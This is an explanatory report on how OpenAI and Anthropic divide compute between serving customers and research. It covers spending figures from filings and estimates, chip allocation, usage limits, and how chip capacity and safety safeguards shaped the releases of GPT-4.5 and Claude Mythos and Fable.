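Falling prices are another reason to be cautious. The company pays for training at today's prices but for much of the serving later, when computing may be cheaper. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly, even though users pay for inference every time. Part of that fall comes from new models, which could replace a long-trained small model before it has paid for itself.

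## How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

OpenAI and Anthropic choose each model's size once, before training it, but they must keep deciding how to divide their compute between serving current models and developing the next ones. The best evidence on Anthropic is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. OpenAI has not published a comparable filing, so the figures for OpenAI come from outside estimates, leaked accounts and a presentation for a computing deal.

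### What accounts can show

Companies sort spending by purpose in their accounts. Compute that produces tokens for paying customers normally falls under cost of revenue, along with expenses such as payment processing. Compute for training and experiments falls under research and development (R&D), along with researchers' salaries.

Some uses of compute are harder to classify. A company can count the cost of answering free users as a cost of revenue or as marketing. When its own engineers use its coding agent, the chips run inference just as they do for a customer, but the cost usually counts as R&D. Reinforcement learning rollouts are also inference, although their purpose is training.

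Suppose a company spends $10 billion on compute as follows:

| Use | Cost | Likely place in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for paying customers | $3 billion | Cost of revenue |
| Answers for free users | $2 billion | Cost of revenue or marketing |
| Use by the company's own staff | $1 billion | Mostly R&D |
| Rollouts and synthetic training data | $1.5 billion | R&D |
| Training runs and other experiments | $2.5 billion | R&D |

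Inference takes 75 per cent of this company's compute and serving takes 50 per cent. If the accountants count the cost of serving free users as marketing, only 30 per cent of the company's compute falls under cost of revenue.

The available figures for the two companies also use different categories. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes Anthropic's cost of revenue as the cost of the tokens it serves to customers. The most detailed breakdown for OpenAI comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which counts final training runs, experiments, synthetic data and basic research as R&D compute.

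Token counts would help settle the matter, because multiplying the number of tokens served by the cost per token gives the cost of serving. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that Anthropic's filing gives neither number. It also omits how much of the contracted computing capacity suppliers have delivered and how much is in use. They compare AI developers with oil and gas producers, which must report how much they produce, the average price they receive and the average cost of a barrel. They want regulators to require similar figures for tokens, with a common definition of a token so that investors can compare companies.

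### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch estimates that about $5 billion of this went to R&D and about $2 billion to serving models. The final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5 cost about $500 million, or 10 per cent of R&D compute spending and 7 per cent of the total.

The other $4.5 billion of R&D compute went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. A scaling experiment trains a series of smaller models to predict how a method will perform with more compute. Many of these experiments fail or lead to changes of plan, and none produces a model that customers use.

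Epoch AI started from press reports that broke down OpenAI's total compute spending. It then estimated what the final training runs of models that OpenAI published or released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 would have cost on rented cloud computers. OpenAI owned little AI hardware at the time, so its cloud spending covered practically all its compute.

The $500 million figure is the least certain, because it depends on estimates for individual models. It also leaves out "derisking runs", the trial runs that prepare for a large training run. Even if the true figure were twice as high, final training runs would account for only a fifth of R&D compute.

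People can disagree about whether training or inference costs more because they count different things as training. OpenAI spent four times as much on serving as on final training runs, but two and a half times as much on R&D as on serving. Someone who counts only the final training run, as in the published cost of DeepSeek-V3, will conclude that serving costs more.

Epoch AI also concludes that if most of the money pays for finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer can build a similar model for a fraction of the original cost. It cautions that the estimate covers only one company in one year.

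### OpenAI since 2024

Research probably took a smaller share of OpenAI's compute in 2025, though it grew in absolute terms. Epoch AI puts projected spending on R&D compute at about $9 billion that year. In a separate analysis, it reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025.

If the two figures cover the same kinds of spending, about $8 billion was left for serving, and R&D's share fell from 71 per cent in 2024 to about 54 per cent in 2025. These estimates are rough because one figure is a projection and "roughly triple" is imprecise. R&D's share would be 60 per cent if the total budget were $15 billion and 45 per cent if it were $20 billion.

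OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 give firmer totals but less detail. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified his reporting, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, received about 81 per cent of the cost of revenue and close to half of all costs.

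Half of $34 billion is $17 billion, about the same as the compute budget implied by Epoch's figures. The match may be partly a coincidence, because OpenAI also rented computers from other companies and its payments to Microsoft probably included Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. These totals don't show how much of the compute was used to serve users.

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put the figure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Financial Times reporting described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The February figure was for compute and the July figure was for "compute and infrastructure", so a broader definition may account for part of the 43 per cent increase.

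If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, the plan leaves about $200 billion a year for the following four years. The same presentation projected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in over the five years, $27 billion less than it had projected in May. Stan notes that partners finance much of the construction, so this shortfall can shrink while spending on compute rises.

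The $856 billion total covers all uses. If OpenAI divided it roughly as it did in 2025, R&D would receive about $460 billion over the five years, more than 90 times what it received in 2024. Even a quarter of the total would give R&D over $210 billion.

### Anthropic's spending

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue grew much faster. In *AI*, a newsletter article on the filing, Parekh (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026.

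Anthropic added its results for the third quarter in an amendment on 2 November. The most exact compute figures for that quarter come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The table combines these sources, and several of the quarterly figures come from subtracting one period's figure from another's.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
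|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| Second, 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $1.77 |
| Third, 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $1.48 |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $0.72 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $0.48 |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.58 |

The ratio rose again in the third quarter of 2026 because Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of compute at short notice, about half of its compute spending that quarter. According to the amendment quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts.

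Anthropic has not said how much more it paid. If short-term compute cost one and a half times as much as the same capacity under a long contract, the quarter's compute would have cost about $8.2 billion at long-term prices instead of $9.9 billion. That would be $0.48 per dollar of revenue, the same as in the second quarter.

Price cuts had a smaller effect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that amount back would lower the ratio only from $0.58 to $0.56.

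OpenAI's ratio looks much worse. If it spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and earns $36 billion, it will have spent $1.39 per dollar of revenue, compared with Anthropic's $0.57 in the first nine months. However, Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud partners as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expects regulators and investors to examine this difference.

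That difference can't account for the whole gap. More than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies kept a fifth of each sale, counting revenue as OpenAI does would raise Anthropic's ratio from $0.57 to about $0.62. If they kept half, the ratio would be about $0.71.

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had far less compute than OpenAI in 2025, but Anthropic is catching up. Since then, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

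### How much of Anthropic's compute serves customers

Anthropic reports compute for serving and research as a single expense, and press coverage of the filing gives no reliable split. Kahn reports a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026 and describes another $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for R&D. But Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense was only $8.9 billion, so the R&D total must also include other costs, such as salaries. Epoch AI similarly could not separate staff costs from other expenses in Anthropic's 2025 spending.

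Serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, a limit that assumes the entire cost of revenue paid for compute. According to Kahn, the cost of revenue grew by 135 per cent in a year, so it was about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. The same calculation gives a limit of 44 per cent for that period.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
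|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Cost of revenue | about $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Highest possible share of compute in cost of revenue | 44% | 27% |
| Compute outside cost of revenue, at least | $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion |

The $6.5 billion may include the cost of answering free users. Serving would reach half of Anthropic's compute only if free users accounted for more than $2 billion, nearly as much as all paying customers. That seems unlikely, because about 80 per cent of the company's revenue comes from business customers who pay by usage. More than half of Anthropic's compute therefore probably went to research and other internal work.

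The $6.5 billion for compute outside serving also pays for rollouts, synthetic data and employees' use of Claude, all of which are inference. A company could therefore use most of its compute for R&D and still run most of its work on hardware designed for inference.

Both parts of the compute bill fell relative to revenue. If the whole cost of revenue was compute, serving paying customers cost about $0.88 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and $0.15 a year later. All other compute fell from $1.13 to $0.40 per dollar. A lower cost per token could explain part of the drop in serving costs, but so could higher revenue per token or a change in how costs were classified.

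Revenue of $16.3 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion give Anthropic a gross margin of about 85 per cent, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's article *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product. It depends on how the company accounts for free users. If Anthropic moved $1 billion of compute for free users from marketing into cost of revenue, its gross margin would fall to 79 per cent, even though its total spending stayed the same.

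Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense. Sacra warns against calculating a gross margin from this ratio, since much of the compute was not used to serve customers.

### Buying capacity before demand is known

Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so by the time a quarter begins it has little control over most of its compute bill, though demand may still differ from what it expected. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that must pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute costs rose by 64 per cent and its revenue by 144 per cent. In the third, compute costs rose by 77 per cent and revenue by 47 per cent, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations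 also contributed to that loss.

Unlike an airline with empty seats, an AI company can use its spare capacity for research. Suppose a company contracts for 100,000 chips and expects to use 60,000 for serving and 40,000 for research. If customers need only 45,000, researchers can have 55,000. If customers need 75,000, the company can take 15,000 chips from research, make customers wait, or rent more chips at the market price. DeepSeek makes a similar adjustment every night, but adjustments over a year involve much larger sums.

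The third-quarter figures show that Anthropic paid for extra chips, but not whether its researchers also had to give up some of theirs.

Anthropic's long-term commitments have grown quickly. According to Rijo, purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in the November amendment, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic expects to incur about half of that before 2031 and almost all the rest by 2045. The total includes:

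- about $161 billion for five-year leases of Google's TPU systems through Broadcom
- about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud
- up to $120.5 billion for the use of SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs through 2029.

Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion under its existing compute contracts in the 12 months after September 2026. Its compute spending in the third quarter was equivalent to about $39 billion a year, so its payments will have to rise by more than three-quarters even if it signs no further contracts.

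Customers have promised far less. Kahn points out that many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, signed contracts guaranteed Anthropic $13.8 billion of future revenue, about a fifth of what it owes over the next year. Anthropic has tried to reduce the mismatch by offering businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

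Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover about two years of payments at that rate. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from 17 November, Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would add $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, which is less than the commitments due within a year.

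Part of the new capacity will come from Anthropic Direct, a plan for dedicated data centres. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) explains that outside partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Anthropic expects to replace expensive short-term compute with this capacity as it becomes available.

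Leasing will also change how Anthropic accounts for compute. It records the expense of a cloud service as the capacity becomes available, but it treats its new equipment leases more like investments and spreads their cost over time. Any comparison of its compute expense in 2026 with later years will need to allow for this change.

The type of hardware matters for such long commitments because a company can't know in 2026 how it will want to divide its compute in 2030. Nvidia's GPUs and TPUs such as Ironwood can both train and serve models, so Anthropic can decide later how to use many of the chips it is paying for. OpenAI has accepted less flexibility in part of its fleet, with Jalapeño and the Cerebras machines it has reserved for serving. That is reasonable if OpenAI is confident that it will always need at least that much capacity for serving.

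### Assigning work to chips

Both companies use several makes of chip, and the best chip for a job depends on the alternatives. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, writes in her essay *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (August 2026) that training, high-volume inference and always-on agents place different demands on hardware. She says OpenAI uses "premium systems where capability matters most" and chooses hardware for efficiency where scale and cost matter more.

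Friar names Microsoft and Nvidia as the foundation of OpenAI's growth, and lists AWS, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave, Oracle, SB Energy and SoftBank as other partners. Having several suppliers lets OpenAI move work to whichever system gives the best performance per dollar, and strengthens its position in price negotiations. Friar describes the aims of this allocation, but doesn't say who decides when researchers and product teams want the same chips.

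Anthropic has built software that its filing calls a "proprietary orchestration layer". According to Forlini, it determines which work runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, across several cloud companies. Anthropic says the software took years of significant investment to build, keeps costs down and makes the company less dependent on any single supplier.

To see where the saving comes from, suppose a company has 1,000 chips of type A and 1,000 of type B, and needs to generate 5 million output tokens a second.

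| | Training tokens per second, per chip | Output tokens per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Type B | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Type A is better at both jobs. If the company uses all its A chips to serve customers, those chips generate the 5 million tokens, and the B chips can train on 4 million tokens a second. If it uses all its B chips for serving instead, they generate 4 million tokens, 200 of the A chips generate the other million, and the remaining 800 A chips can train on 8 million tokens a second. With the second arrangement, customers get the same service and the company does twice as much training without buying any hardware.

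Economists call this comparative advantage. It depends on how much training the company gives up for each output token, which is two training tokens on type A but only one on type B.

Placement is much harder in practice. Moving a model from TPUs to Trainium takes engineering work, and the model's weights and its users' caches have to be in the right data centre. Contracts may also limit what a company can do with rented machines. The software is most valuable when the same model can already run well on several kinds of chip.

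Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, but they also invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from its orders. Placement software gives some protection, but only if another supplier has chips to spare.

### Revenue per chip and limits on usage

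Companies also have to decide which customers and models get the chips used for serving. A natural measure is revenue per chip, which is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens a chip can produce. Sacra lists Anthropic's prices per million output tokens as $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Anthropic does not publish how fast chips run these models, so the speeds in this example are invented. If a chip could generate 6 million Sonnet tokens or 1 million Fable tokens in an hour, Sonnet would earn $60 and Fable $50, so the more expensive model would bring in less money per chip.

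Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so Anthropic's revenue per token depends on how much they use. Its Pro plan costs $20 a month, and its Max plans cost $100 or $200 with higher usage allowances. A Pro subscriber who generated 10 million Sonnet tokens in a month would pay $2 per million, a fifth of the normal price, while one who generated 1 million would pay $20 per million. The allowances keep the heaviest users from taking up chips that Anthropic could use to earn more elsewhere. Subscriptions brought in 21 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

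Usage limits save the most compute when they apply at the busiest times. Suppose a service needs 100,000 chips at its daily peak. If limits cut the peak to 80,000, the company can give the other 20,000 chips to research around the clock. Without the limits, researchers could use those chips only outside busy hours.

Companies can also use prices to get a similar effect without refusing anyone. Anthropic charges less for batch processing of work that can wait until chips are free. With either limits or discounts, a customer who has to wait may try a competitor.

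Anthropic wants to improve its revenue per dollar of compute, but that metric is less useful for deciding how much compute to give research. Serving customers earns money immediately, while an experiment earns nothing until its result improves a product, and most results never do. If managers always moved chips to the use with the highest current revenue, research would get none, so someone has to set its share by judgement. The theoretical argument for splitting compute roughly equally between making and running a model offers a starting point, but it leaves out experiments, which used most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

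### Whether serving takes compute away from research

A rising serving share could slow research, because a company's supply of chips is nearly fixed over a few months and each chip used to serve customers is unavailable for experiments. Demand also seems to exceed supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet full demand. Two months later, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

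Friar takes the opposite view, arguing that efficient serving attracts more customers, whose payments fund further research, infrastructure and safety work. On this view, a company with more customers can afford more research than one that keeps its chips for researchers.

Research can get more compute even as its share of the total falls. In OpenAI's rough figures, R&D's share of compute fell from 71 per cent in 2024 to about 54 per cent in 2025, while the R&D compute budget rose from $5 billion to about $9 billion.

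Serving may not have taken a larger share of Anthropic's compute. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, revenue grew fourteenfold and cost of revenue a little more than doubled, while compute spending outside cost of revenue grew about fivefold. Unless free users took up much of that fivefold increase, these numbers give little support to the idea that paying customers crowded out research.

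Customers also paid for nearly all of that research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $13.9 billion left after its cost of revenue. It spent $9.7 billion on R&D and about $4.9 billion on other costs, which left an operating loss of $0.7 billion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 covered less than 40 per cent of its costs, so investors and lenders paid for much of its research. Friar's argument fits Anthropic's finances in 2026 better than OpenAI's in 2025.

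The delay between earning money and receiving chips limits the argument. Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar of its cost of revenue in the first half of 2026. If extra serving earned as much, using a research chip to serve customers for a month would pay for several months of chip time later. But contracts are signed 12 to 18 months ahead, so much of that chip time might arrive more than a year after the researchers needed it. Postponing an experiment can delay a model's release, and a competitor may run the experiment first.

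Short-term rental shortens the delay but costs more. If it costs 1.5 times as much, $7 buys as much compute as about $4.70 would under a long contract, which is still far more than the company gave up. The real return on an extra chip is probably lower than this average, because the company serves its most profitable customers first and revenue must also cover salaries and other costs.

Short-term rental also works only while somebody has chips to rent. When every developer tries to spend its revenue on more compute at the same time, some of the money goes to higher prices instead of more chips. For example, Anthropic's purchase of $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter may have protected its research from a surge in demand, but the same money would have bought considerably more capacity if the company had ordered it a year earlier.

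## GPT-4.5, Claude Mythos and the delay before users get a new model

A new flagship model usually costs more to serve than the one it replaces, and the company has to run it on a fleet that is already busy. Suppose the fleet can serve 100 trillion tokens a day with the current model, and the new model needs five times as much chip time per token. If the company moved every chip to the new model, it could serve only 20 trillion. Hardware that is 1.7 times as efficient, as Jalapeño was in OpenAI's test with DeepSeek R1, would raise that to 34 trillion. In both cases, most of today's use would have to stay on the old model or stop.

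A company in this position can respond in four ways. The table gives an example of what the original fleet could serve per day under each.

| Response | Tokens served per day |
|---|---|
| Keep the new model unreleased | 100 trillion from the old model |
| Release it to a few customers | 2 trillion from the new model, 90 trillion from the old |
| Release it at a high price or with tight limits | 10 trillion from the new model, 50 trillion from the old |
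| Release a smaller version that costs 1.5 times as much as the old model | 67 trillion from the smaller version |

Companies also do all these things for reasons unrelated to chips. A company may limit a model to vetted customers because the model could help criminals, or charge a high price because customers will pay it. Outsiders seldom learn about models that companies never release, so the public evidence mostly concerns the other three responses.

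### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on 27 February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), ChatGPT Pro subscribers and paying developers could use it immediately. Plus and Team subscribers would get it the following week, and Enterprise and Edu customers the week after that.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed a shortage of chips. He said the company had wanted to launch GPT-4.5 for Plus and Pro subscribers together, but "we've been growing a lot and are out of GPUs", Quartz reported. According to TechSpot, users had already noticed slow answers from GPT-4o, the standard model, and OpenAI planned to install tens of thousands of GPUs the next week. The shortage delayed access for Plus subscribers by about a week.

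Developers did not have to wait for GPT-4.5, but they paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) says this was 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Lockwood, who worked on large training clusters at Microsoft, uses the price to estimate the hardware. If OpenAI earned the same margin on both models, GPT-4.5 needed 15 times as many GPUs per copy. If GPT-4o ran on one server with eight H100s, each copy of GPT-4.5 needed about 120 GPUs. Both assumptions are guesses. OpenAI may also have raised the price to discourage use because it was short of GPUs, in which case GPT-4.5 needed fewer GPUs than this estimate.

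At launch, OpenAI warned that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in its API, the interface through which developers use its models. It was weighing the cost of serving the model against "building future models". According to Lockwood, OpenAI announced the withdrawal in April 2025 and shut the model down in July, so developers had it for about five months.

Cost was only part of the reason. In OpenAI's own tests, people preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57 to 63 per cent of comparisons, a modest lead for such an expensive model. The small reasoning model o3-mini did much better than GPT-4.5 on technical work, scoring 87.3 per cent against 36.7 on the 2024 AIME maths competition and 61 per cent against 38 on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* recommends GPT-4.1 or o3 for most uses. Each costs $2 per million input tokens, less than a thirtieth of GPT-4.5's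 price.

Later OpenAI flagship models were far cheaper than GPT-4.5. *Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 for input and $30 for output in June 2026, a fifteenth and a fifth of GPT-4.5's prices. OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 series.

### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that build or protect important software. *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic gave them up to $100 million of free credits, after which they paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If they spent all $100 million on output, the credits would buy 800 billion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek's service generated in five days in early 2025.

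Anthropic's stated reason was security. The model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, and attackers could use the same ability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the company hoped to offer such models to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* says officials also cited security. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). It then extended access to about 150 more organisations before releasing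 its next version in June. That supports Anthropic's reply, but serving 200 organisations is much easier than serving the public.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for its vetted partners. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check Fable's conversations for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

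Much of the preparation for this release was safety work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes internal evaluations and attacks on the safeguards by Anthropic's staff and outside testers. Anthropic also offered rewards to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. Testers found none in more than 1,000 hours under that programme, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

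| Date in 2026 | Model | Access | Price per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing | $25 and $125 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | General | $10 and $50 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Vetted organisations | $10 and $50 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | General | $10 and $50 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | General | $8 and $40 |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | $8 and $40 |

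Capacity did limit Fable 5 for subscribers. API customers had full access from the first day because they pay for every token. At API prices, a $20 monthly subscription covers only 400,000 of Fable 5's output tokens. Anthropic therefore planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks, then charge subscribers extra for it until there was enough capacity to include it again.

The US interrupted this plan on 12 June by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The company had no reliable way to identify them, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Subscribers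 could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they again had to pay extra, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*.

Access has since become cheaper. Fable 5.1 kept the same base price, but Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports a lower charge for text the model has already processed. iGeeksBlog's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs* says that this charge fell from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens and that the model was available only on paid plans. Coding agents benefit most. The median request in the AgentX benchmark, with 96 per cent of its input cached, would fall in cost from about $0.22 to $0.11.

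Fable 5.2 cut the base price by a fifth and generates tokens up to 30 per cent faster. A fast mode offers up to 2.5 times the speed for double the price, compared with six times the price for Opus 4.6's fast mode (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

### Separating security from serving cost

Fable and Mythos are the same model, but according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic still restricts Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, while anyone can buy Fable 5.2 at the same price. A token from either should cost about the same to generate, so a shortage of chips cannot explain why only Mythos is restricted.

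The limits on subscribers in June had a different cause, which Anthropic said was capacity. Misuse cannot explain why subscribers had less access, because API customers were using the same Fable 5 with the same safeguards.

The causes of the April delay are harder to separate. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as its successor, which is consistent with its being expensive to serve. But Anthropic has not explained how it lowered the price, and the successor may have been smaller, run on better hardware or earned a lower margin. If Anthropic's account is right, it would not have released Mythos Preview to everyone before its safeguards were ready, even with unlimited chips, so any chip shortage may not have added to the delay.

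### Nesov's argument about scale-up domains

Serving a very large model depends on how well chips work together as well as on how many there are. A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators joined by links fast enough for them to work as one machine, such as eight GPUs in a server or 72 in one of Nvidia's NVL72 racks. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues that a domain's memory limits the size of model a company can serve cheaply at a reasonable speed, so companies have to wait for systems with more memory per domain, such as the NVL72 or large groups of TPUs, before they can serve bigger models this way.

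In Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the argument takes the form of a calculation. If a model is too large for one domain, the operator can put its layers on several, and each token passes through them in turn. Suppose weights fill half the memory of every domain and users' KV caches fill the other half. Let N be the number of domains and T the time it takes to read a whole domain's memory. A token has to wait while each domain reads its weights, which takes N × T/2 in total. Each domain reads only the caches of the requests it is processing at that moment, a share of 1/N, so the caches add T/2 however many domains there are:

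time per decode step = (N + 1) × T/2

Nesov sets a target of 80 tokens a second for each user and assumes that speculative decoding produces three tokens per step. Each step can then take up to 37.5 milliseconds, which determines the largest possible N. If parameters are stored at 4 bits each and fill half of a domain's memory, the largest model has roughly N times as many parameters as a domain has bytes of memory.

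| Scale-up domain | Memory | Time to read it all | Most domains in a row | Largest model, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s | 640 GB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| Server with 8 H200s | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 NVL72 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 NVL72 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin NVL72 | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |

The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 but no more bandwidth, so reading all of its memory takes longer and its limit is lower. Rubin has the same amount of memory as the GB300 but reads it almost three times as fast.

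Nesov then estimates the model size developers would have wanted, given their training compute. He assumes mixture-of-experts models with about an eighth of their parameters active and gets 4.2 trillion parameters for 2024, 7.2 trillion for 2025 and 10 trillion for 2026. The servers common in 2024 could handle only a quarter to a third of the desired size, so developers had to build smaller models or accept slow and expensive ones.

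New systems do not remove the limit immediately, because it takes time to build enough of them. The GB200 rack came out in 2024, but *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* dates the first gigawatt-scale installations to 2026. Nesov expected OpenAI to keep a smaller flagship until the middle or end of that year, and to restrict any larger model through its price or usage limits. He thought Google and Anthropic had an advantage because 256 of Google's Ironwood TPUs form a domain with 50 terabytes of memory. A company with few users might also be able to serve a larger model earlier, since it needs fewer racks.

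jianyuh (2026), in *Token economics*, likewise argues that the size of the scale-up domain limits a model's total parameters, while arithmetic limits the active ones. But the same article points out that extra inactive parameters bring diminishing returns. In one comparison, it took 64 times as many total parameters to make the active ones about four times as efficient. A company with small domains therefore loses less quality than the difference in model size suggests.

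### How well the argument fits the releases

GPT-4.5 fits Nesov's argument well. He estimates that it has about 7.2 trillion parameters and notes that OpenAI released it before NVL72 racks were available to serve it. Five servers with eight B200s each could hold the model, but each user would get at most 44 tokens a second. By the same method, serving it on H100s would take 12 servers (96 GPUs) at 4 bits per parameter or 23 servers (184 GPUs) at 8 bits. Lockwood's estimate of 120 GPUs, derived from the price, lies between the two. This rough agreement is encouraging, but both estimates start from guesses.

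The argument does not explain why OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, because hardware suited to the model was on its way at the time. Nesov says OpenAI never released a reasoning version of the model after it had more racks of that hardware.

Mythos is harder to judge because Anthropic has not published its size. Nesov guesses that Mythos 5 has about 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model would fit in one GB200 rack, so the size of the domain would not have prevented a release in 2026. A shortage of suitable systems could still have limited how many people used it.

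A commenter on Nesov's earlier post objected that DeepSeek's technical report describes serving V3 on 320 GPUs across 40 servers. A decode unit in DeepSeek's later 144-GPU arrangement had 11.5 terabytes of memory, almost as much as a GB200 rack, without Nvidia's larger domain. But each user received only 20 to 22 tokens a second, about a quarter of Nesov's target. In reply to a similar objection, Nesov doubted that the method could keep much larger models fast without raising their cost, because each token must cross the slower network twice per layer. DeepSeek's example shows that small domains do not rule out large models if users accept slower answers.

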